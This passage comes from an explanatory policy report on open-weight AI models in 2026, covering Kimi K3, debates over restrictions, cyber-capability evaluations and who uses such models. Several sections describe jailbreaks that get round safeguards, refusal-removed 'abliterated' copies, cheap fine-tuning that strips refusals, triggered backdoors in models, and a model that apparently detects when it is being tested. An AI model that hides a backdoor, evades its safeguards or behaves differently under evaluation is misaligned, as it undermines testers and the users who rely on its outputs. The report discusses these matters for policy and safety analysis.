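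There is no public sign that the government had used any of these measures against Moonshot by the start of December 2026. The Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List on 25 November, but Moonshot was not one of them. They were the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in Southeast Asia, which the department considered likely to divert advanced chips (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) lists them). The rule on chips in overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November, affected Moonshot most. It may slow development of Moonshot's next model but doesn't restrict anyone's use of K3.

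### The industry's open letter

Nvidia and Microsoft led the opposition to restrictions with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), dated 24 July. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, signed over the following weekend. The letter had 235 signatories on 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and a later copy lists about 270. Anthropic is not among them. The signatories include Lambert's Interconnects and many companies that build on open models or rent out the computers that run them. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) notes that Nvidia also benefits, since wider use of AI means more chip sales.

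The letter makes three economic claims. Open weights widen access, because a startup or university can build on an advanced model without training its own or paying frontier prices for routine work. They increase competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers as well as among model developers. They also give customers more control, since an organisation that holds the model can keep its data private, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one supplier. The Fable shutdown had recently shown how quickly customers could lose such a supplier.

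The security claims are more ambitious. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers cannot control them after release, but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. Hugging Face's experience supports this, although it shows only that open weights helped one defender, and an attacker can download the same model. The signatories also claim that outside scrutiny makes AI safer, because many researchers can examine an open model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. This argument relies on the comparison with open-source software that Seger and colleagues questioned in 2023.

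Finally, the letter defends distillation as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models. It calls unlawful extraction from closed models a legitimate concern, but favors addressing it through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of broad restrictions on the technique. That approach would still allow penalties against Moonshot if the government proved its case.

The letter never mentions China or Moonshot, although the measures in the news targeted Chinese models. A government could agree with every claim in it about access and competition and still try to replace K3 with American open weights. The startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies addressed that possibility more directly in a separate letter of 22 July. They argued that denying American startups models available abroad would raise their costs, while foreign competitors could still use any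 model.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, a risk that hardly depends on whether the weights are public. He also feared misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks. He wrote that open weights might well increase that danger, but that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce it, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

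Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and act against smuggling.
- Deter industrial-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
- Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, while exempting weaker ones such as those from startups and universities.

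All three measures could help Anthropic commercially. The chip controls and the action on distillation would slow Moonshot and other cheaper competitors, and testing costs would fall on them as well as on Anthropic. Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Testing could also prevent some open releases, depending on what happens to a model that fails, which Amodei did not specify. A company that runs a failed model on its own servers can add filters, but a developer who wants to publish the weights has to fix the model itself or not publish it.

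Even so, Amodei and the letter's signatories agree on a lot. He accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for at least some uses, strengthen competition. Both sides oppose a general ban and favour targeted action on distillation, although Amodei wants the government to do more about it. They still disagree on two factual questions.

One question is whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories cite cybersecurity, where a defender can run a capable model on its own code and patch the flaws before anyone exploits them. Amodei's main example is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. These examples are compatible, because openness could favour defenders in software, at least those who patch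 quickly, and attackers in biology. An answer for one field therefore shouldn't decide policy for the other.

They also disagree about whether openness makes safeguards easier to develop. The signatories expect a large community to find better ones. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, because guardrails are very hard to apply to a model that others can modify, though he mentions promising research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. Part of the dispute comes from treating inventing safeguards and keeping them in place as one task. Access to weights clearly helps researchers study a model and invent safeguards, but it also lets users remove them, so a method invented on open models might work best on closed ones.

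Both sides say that evidence should settle these questions, but the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. The difference may be modest for a hosted model, since the host can withdraw it when harm appears. It matters more for open weights, because waiting for demonstrated harm means acting after the dangerous copies have spread.

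### The case for banning Chinese models

The best argument for a ban on Chinese models concerns backdoors rather than distillation. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or situation triggers something harmful, such as inserting a security flaw into code. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned the Commerce Department in a letter of 29 July (Cotton, 2026) that Chinese models might contain such backdoors and that auditing gives only limited assurance. If inspection cannot reliably find a backdoor, knowing which government can put pressure on the developer may be one of the few useful ways to judge the risk. The Kaspersky decision was based on similar reasoning.

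Running a model locally keeps data away from servers in China, but any backdoor comes with the weights. According to Just Security, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when prompts touched on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The effect may not be deliberate, and R1 is an older model from another company, but the finding shows that politics can affect code in ways a customer wouldn't expect. It is also hard to confine a ban to sensitive work, because code written for a startup may later end up with a defence contractor. Supporters can add that a ban would be less disruptive now, before thousands of companies come to depend on these models.

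Amodei's objection to a ban does not apply to this argument. Legitimate American businesses are unlikely to misuse K3, but they are the users a backdoor would harm. Because they would mostly obey a ban, this is a rare case in which a national rule would reach the people at risk.

The argument still does not justify a general ban. Cotton says that backdoors may exist, but not that anyone has found one in K3. A ban based on origin would also stop researchers from looking for them, even though a university studying K3 on an isolated machine endangers nobody. Enforcing a ban against private copies would be difficult, and a China specialist at the Brookings Institution called it "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available, according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026). Cotton himself asked for less. He wanted the government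 to support American models and forbid its contractors to use Chinese ones, which would protect the most sensitive systems while leaving most private users alone.

### Punishing fraud instead of distillation

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, proposed a way to act against Moonshot without restricting its models. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), he argues that the government should punish fraud rather than distillation. Breaking a host's terms is usually a civil matter between companies, but inventing identities and building systems to evade security controls may violate computer fraud and wire fraud laws. Under this approach, a laboratory would not be punished for training on the open internet or on the outputs of an open model.

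This is close to the narrower offence that critics of H.R. 8283 had requested, and it would protect the Canadian university that trains on outputs it has paid for. Fedasiuk would put it into practice in four steps:

1. CAISI, or another independent body, learns to verify a distillation attack and to distinguish one from training on openly available data.
2. The government sanctions laboratories that conduct such attacks, along with the middlemen who supply their accounts.
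3. The Federal Trade Commission requires AI services to disclose which base model they use and where they process customers' data.
4. The government and the leading laboratories support American open-weight models, with computing power for developers and advance purchases by the Pentagon.

Verification is the most valuable step, since the evidence so far has come from the companies that consider themselves victims. Fedasiuk thinks that sanctioning a foreign company on its accuser's internal analysis raises due process questions. By that standard, the government's public case on K3 did not yet justify sanctions in August. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests using the US International Trade Commission instead, where the accuser would have to prove its case. But the commission can bar infringing goods from the American market, so a successful case could end in a ban on K3. It is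 unclear how such an order would work on a file that people have already downloaded.

Fedasiuk acknowledges that sanctions cannot withdraw published weights and that a determined laboratory could route its queries through companies in other countries. He hopes sanctions would make large campaigns slower and more expensive, but he puts the main responsibility for preventing them on the laboratories that run the APIs, which he calls "embarrassingly porous".

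His disclosure rule is the only one of the four steps that would apply to existing users of K3. It would let a customer refuse a product built on a Chinese model without forbidding anyone to build one. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* objects that such a label means little unless the government also publishes thorough tests of the model behind it. The burden could be modest for a company that knows what it is running, but it would be greater for a small developer whose model descends from several others, because the rule would have to specify how far back disclosure must go.

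## What tests show about the risk of open weights

Amodei and the signatories of the open letter agreed that governments should decide how to treat open weights based on evidence. By the end of 2026, governments, companies and independent researchers had tested several leading open-weight models, mostly for their ability to attack computer systems. They had published much less about biological risk or about what people do with downloaded models.

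### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and measured the gap as the time since the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better.

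The size of the gap depends on what "clearly better" means. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher score, the gap grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Their error ranges overlap widely, so Kimi K2.6 may count as having caught up under the first method, but not under the second.

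Epoch warns that even six months may understate how far open models trail closed ones. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data are imperfect, and some outside companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

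CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found a wider gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on a private test than on a public one. On a well-known public coding test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The public test may be too easy to separate the leading models, but a buyer or regulator who saw only that result would think the two were much closer than they are. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

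The most detailed public comparison of open-weight and frontier models on cyberattacks is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner's work to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where an attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it.

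AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model AISI tested. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyberattacks even at release.

AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In the first, a model receives 41 known flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run JavaScript, and tries to turn each into a working attack. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

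The second test used AISI's simulated network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. One success in ten is weak evidence about K3's true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker who holds the weights can keep trying without a host noticing. If the true rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. (On a real network, the failures might alert the defenders, which the simulation doesn't model.)

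Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which followed in August, came much closer to the closed models on some tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.AI's claim that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* cites results from Anthropic, a competitor, in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only that April.

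GLM-5.3 did less well at longer attacks. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, while GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Irregular also found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the runs in which GLM-5.3 successfully found flaws in open-source code, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, so the model might do worse on software it has never seen.

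Estimates of GLM-5.3's overall lag in cyberattacks also differ. The Straits Times reports an American government estimate of about four months, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven.

| Who estimated | What they measured | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available each day | 4 months (6 if stricter) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
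| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### What a few months buys defenders

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A few months can make a large difference in ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as the best models can. Two closed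 models have since exceeded that trend.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows how much a prepared defender can do in that time. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both the model and big improvements in Mozilla's own methods for directing models and filtering the results.

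But fixing a bug doesn't protect users until they install the update. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000. So the fixes that defenders make during their head start can also help attackers, at least for a while.

The gap helps a hospital running old equipment less than it helps Mozilla. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. The gap does not help defenders who lack access to the best closed models. If Amodei is right that a defence against a new biological weapon takes years, a four-month gap would make little difference against such a weapon.

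In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated network that AISI had hardened and built without a deliberate attack path. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one might do the same in the first half of 2027. But AISI had cautioned in July that its estimate of this lag could not predict whether open models would match the closed models' latest jumps. The network also had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

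### Which safeguards survive release

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But when CAISI told it to build attacks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

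Anthropic found a similar weakness in GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while none of them worked on Claude with its safeguards on. But hosted models can also be jailbroken. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

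As CAISI points out, these tests show only the least an attacker could do with open weights, because users can train the refusals away. Altered copies are easy to find. CBS News found that Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a common name for versions with the refusals removed. That count doesn't show how many of these models are capable or how many people use them for harm.

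Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous a well-resourced attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that they trained one version on biological tasks with web browsing and another on hacking challenges. Both did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss added at most a little biological ability.

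OpenAI was testing its own product, and the comparison is only as reliable as its baseline. A later attacker might also have better training methods. Even so, this design suits open weights better than a test of the model as published, because it measures what the model could do after someone else trains it further.

Another approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch. They then tried to put the knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

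This is the most encouraging result so far for publishing weights safely, but the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth of Kimi K3's size, and the researchers measured knowledge with proxy questions, not laboratory work. They also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because fixing a flaw in code takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting one.

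Filtering also forces a developer to choose between a model that has the knowledge and one that lacks it. Modular training is meant to confine the knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove before publishing the rest. In July Amodei said that Anthropic was researching modular training with AE Studio, but he gave no results. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a related method, which was used to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of making a model forget. That might deter a casual user, but probably not a determined group with enough computing power.

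### Misuse that people have documented

The best-documented misuse of language models involves hosted models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few. In 2026 it disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and CBS News notes that Anthropic could see this partly because it hosts the model.

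Cases involving open-weight language models are rarer. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to write commands for collecting information from infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. A programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the model added little. The malware also accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, which left a trace that a private copy would not have.

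The clearest harm from open weights involves image models. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found nearly 3,000 illegal AI-made images of child sexual abuse on one dark-web forum. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them. These findings support Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open image models had already added considerable risk. This harm has little to do with the frontier abilities that most government tests measure.

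Counting published cases is a poor way to compare misuse of hosted and open-weight models. Suppose 1,000 criminals misuse each kind, and investigators detect 20% of those using hosted models but only 1% of those using open-weight models. The public record would contain 200 hosted cases and 10 open-weight cases, despite equal misuse. Nobody knows the real detection rates, and hosts choose which cases to disclose. Criminals may in fact prefer hosted models because these are more capable and need no expensive hardware. Reports of attacks often don't identify the model used. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), for example, mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department without naming the models.

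The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that open-weight language models are safe, and no evidence of a large hidden problem. None of the language-model cases shows an open-weight model causing serious harm that would not have happened without it.

### Whether a test could separate safe from unsafe releases

Testing before release could already distinguish some models by their ability to build cyberattacks. K3 could not build the most serious kind of attack from any of the 41 browser flaws. A month later, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. These results would have given an official good reason to treat K3 and GLM-5.3 differently, but they would not have shown whether the benefits of publishing GLM-5.3 outweighed the risk.

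The test would need to be more like OpenAI's than most tests in 2026 were. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested. Officials would also need private tasks, since a model can memorise public ones, and enough time to use them. They ran only some of their tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and they based its overall cyber rating on a single benchmark. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work. That may be enough time to run existing tests, but it is probably too short to repeat OpenAI's exercise on a model that size.

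Biology is much harder to judge. AISI reported in 2025 that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus than the internet alone did. That finding is not specific to open weights, and AISI warns against applying its cyber gap to other fields. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. A model could fail such a test by giving confident but wrong answers, or pass it by refusing to answer, even though a user can remove the refusals.

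Even a thorough test would probably miss some risks. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and Anzen Research, a little-known group, reports that K3 nearly always detected this. Testers may also miss a backdoor unless they happen to trigger it. A model that is harmless on its own may become dangerous after release if someone connects it to better tools or finds a cheaper way to train it further.

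A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it, but can correct a mistaken decision to withhold one by publishing it later, although the delay would hurt people waiting to use the model. When test results are unclear, this is a reason to start with hosted access and publish the weights only after further testing.

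## Who uses open weights and what a restriction would cost

Holding back or banning a model also affects people who would have used it lawfully. When NTIA weighed open weights in 2024, there was little evidence on who these people were or what they gained. The most detailed public record since then is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), which want Americans to rely less on Chinese models. During a seven-month investigation, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the company behind Cursor), and consulted AI developers, cybersecurity executives, federal agencies and academics.

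Everyone involved had a reason to slant their accounts. The two Republican chairmen wanted to show how far Chinese models had spread, though they had little reason to praise the models. The companies knew Congress was examining them, so they had reason to play down their dependence on the models and emphasise their precautions.

### Three companies under investigation

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on a service provider's machines in the United States. According to House committee figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a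 lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

DoorDash uses more models but apparently depends less on each. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it counted 25 Chinese model families that it had put to more than trivial use, meaning that each had cost $5,000 or more to run. That is a small amount for a company of its size.

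Anysphere, which built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That concern is about what governments might do and doesn't imply that anyone found a flaw in Kimi. Anysphere also has an unusual alternative in SpaceX's Grok models. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that SpaceX bought the company in August and is developing Grok with Cursor's help.

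All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed of response and flexibility, according to Uren's *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". While still investigating, the chairmen recognised in a letter to DoorDash that American companies might choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower costs and customisation, and to avoid relying on a few proprietary suppliers. The House Homeland Security Committee quoted the letter in its July announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

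Airbnb's main precaution was to run the models in the United States, which the committees agree greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Uren quotes several other precautions that DoorDash described to the committees. DoorDash checks model files with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. It accepts only secure file formats, because some others can run hidden code when opened. It also treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

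A hash can show that DoorDash has the same file the developer published, but not that the file is free of backdoors. Treating the model's actions as untrusted is more useful against a backdoor, because other software can stop a harmful action whatever caused it. In Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies predicts that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. DoorDash's answers are evidence that not every company does this, but they are the company's own description, and many smaller users probably take fewer precautions.

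Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to a Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Sanctions that only prohibited payments would therefore have little effect on them. A rule against using the models, or against renting machines to run them, would affect both companies.

### What the usage figures count

OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' requests to many models. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60% of the token requests it handled from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

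OpenRouter's figure could be too high or too low, and nobody knows which error is larger. It may exaggerate the share of open weights in American AI use, because a company that buys everything from OpenAI or Anthropic has little need for a service that switches between models. But it also leaves out models that people run on their own machines. The committees warn that spending data from such services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models for this reason.

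A share of tokens is also different from a share of spending. If each closed-model token on OpenRouter cost 30 times as much as each open-weight one, the open models' 60% of tokens would account for only about 5% of spending. At July's output prices of $15 per million tokens for Moonshot's K3 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable, they would account for about 31%. Customers may be sending large amounts of routine work to cheap open models while spending most of their money on closed ones.

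Download counts cover private users, but they have other problems. The committees say that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that Qwen had the largest family of models on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 derivatives. Chinese laboratories produced seven of the ten most downloaded models there in November and December 2025, according to coverage of the paper on longform.social.

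These counts include users outside the United States, and they are weak evidence of how much anyone uses a model after downloading it. Airbnb could download a model once and use it for millions of conversations, and a programmer's automated test might download the same file every night without anyone using the model. Many of the 100,000 derivatives may have no users. The counts do show that a rule against Qwen would have to deal with a very large number of altered copies, many of them made by people with no connection to Alibaba.

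### Is it really 30 times cheaper?

The committees call cost a "major part" of the appeal of Chinese models and say that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token through an API. The gap can be much smaller, as with Fable, whose output cost only a little over three times as much as K3's. As Uren notes, the committees did not work out what it costs a company to run an open-weight model itself.

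That cost depends heavily on how busy the machines are:

Cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × H / (3,600 × r × u)

H is the hourly cost of the machines, r is the number of tokens they can produce per second, and u is the fraction of that capacity the company uses. Suppose a server costs $40 an hour and can produce 5,000 tokens a second. If it is always busy, a million tokens cost about $2.20. At 10% of capacity they cost about $22, which is more than Moonshot charged for K3's output through its API. The company has to use about 15% of the server's capacity to match a price of $15, before it pays anyone to look after the machine. (These are invented figures, and real ones vary a lot with the model and hardware.)

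Airbnb's steady stream of support cases suits private machines. A small law firm that asks a few dozen questions a day might save money by renting access to a model, and would run its own mainly for confidentiality.

A lower price per token can also overstate the saving, because a cheaper model may need more tokens and fail more often. If a model costs a thirtieth as much per token but needs three times as many tokens and succeeds half as often, each successful task costs a fifth as much. That saving is still large, but it is much smaller than the advertised one and doesn't account for the cost of noticing and correcting the failures.

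A large company might be able to afford even the full 30-fold price increase. If each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries took 2,000 tokens, at 50 cents per million tokens on an open-weight model, the bill would be about $91,000 a year. At 30 times the price it would be about $2.7 million, which Airbnb could pay but a startup selling a similar service might not. The congressional investigation shows that companies prefer these models for some jobs, but not how much they save.

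### Hugging Face and the refused investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse a break-in at its servers, but the safeguards on hosted models blocked its attempts. It turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, for that reason rather than to save money.

The safeguards could not easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker, since both can submit the same code with the same question. GLM-5.2 was no better at telling them apart. It was useful to Hugging Face because it refuses less, the same permissiveness that CAISI found in its tests.

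This case shows that a host's safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open-weight model can help when they do. It doesn't show how much longer the investigation would have taken without one. To measure that, somebody would have to give comparable teams the same evidence and different models, including a hosted model with safeguards relaxed for approved defenders. An American open-weight model might also have been good enough. Hugging Face's business is distributing open models and it knows how to run them, so a hospital or town council might not have been able to do the same.

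One attack also can't show that the harm from open weights outweighs the benefit. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China cite public reports that someone breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source testing tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Even if those reports are right, the attacker might have succeeded with another model or ordinary hacking tools.

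The committees say it took an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.AI's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny. A criminal can afford that, but so can a security company that needs a model to examine malicious code without refusing.

### What could replace a restricted model

How much a restriction would hurt users depends on what they could use instead. Suppose the government bars Americans from downloading new Chinese models or renting them through a cloud company, but lets people keep the copies they already have. This would affect the five uses differently.

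| Use | Hosted American model | American open-weight model | Older downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private deployment | Not if the data must stay on the premises | Yes, for much routine work | Yes |
| Adaptation to one's own data | Partly, on the host's terms | Yes, after new training and tests | Yes |
| Research on a model's internals | No | For general questions | Only for that version |
| Defensive security work | If the host approves the user | If it is capable enough | For a while |
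| Teacher or base model | Only with the host's permission | Yes, though often a weaker one | Yes |

Which substitutes remain depends on the restriction. A ban on using any Chinese model would also rule out the older copies. A limit on publishing very capable models, whatever their origin, would still allow the older copies but could prevent an American company from publishing the replacement.

Among private deployments, a restriction would be easiest to adapt to where privacy is a preference rather than a requirement. Airbnb already runs its models on another company's machines, so it could probably move some work to a hosted model quickly, though it would pay more. An organisation that cannot send its records to an outside provider needs weights it can run itself, but a smaller American model may be enough for sorting letters or summarising notes. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is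 Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models fit on a personal device, and most organisations lack the hardware for the largest ones, such as K3, anyway. DoorDash said it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

Adapted models take longer to replace. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash told the committees it could take up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. The company can train another model on its own data, but its adjustments to the old weights don't carry over. Redoing that work can be expensive. Cursor says most of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into further training. It would have to repeat much of that training on a new base model.

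Research would suffer most from the loss of open weights, even though few researchers need the newest model. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, tried to restore filtered knowledge through further training, which nobody can do to a model that returns only text. An American open-weight model would be enough for that kind of study. But researchers couldn't use it to find out whether K3 contains a backdoor, or why DeepSeek R1 wrote worse code on politically sensitive subjects, so a ban would need an exemption for research on the Chinese models themselves.

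In security work, a delay of a few days can matter more than a difference in price. Hosts can approve defenders in advance, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos 5 to vetted users, and an approved team might get a much stronger model than any open one. But a company that first applies during a break-in may have to wait while the intruder is still active. A team that has already prepared the machines to run a downloaded copy can use it at once. The copy becomes less useful as attackers adopt newer models, which an American ban wouldn't stop them from using. The House Homeland Security Committee raised this problem in July, when it asked whether American policy would force "cyber defenders" to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

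The last use, as a teacher or base model, affects the supply of all the other substitutes. American open-weight developers such as Thinking Machines and Nvidia have used Chinese models as teachers, and American hosts generally prohibit customers from using their models' outputs this way. If a ban removed the Chinese models before American companies offered access to their own as teachers, these developers would lose some of their best training material just as everyone else began to depend on their models.

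### Six months for an American replacement

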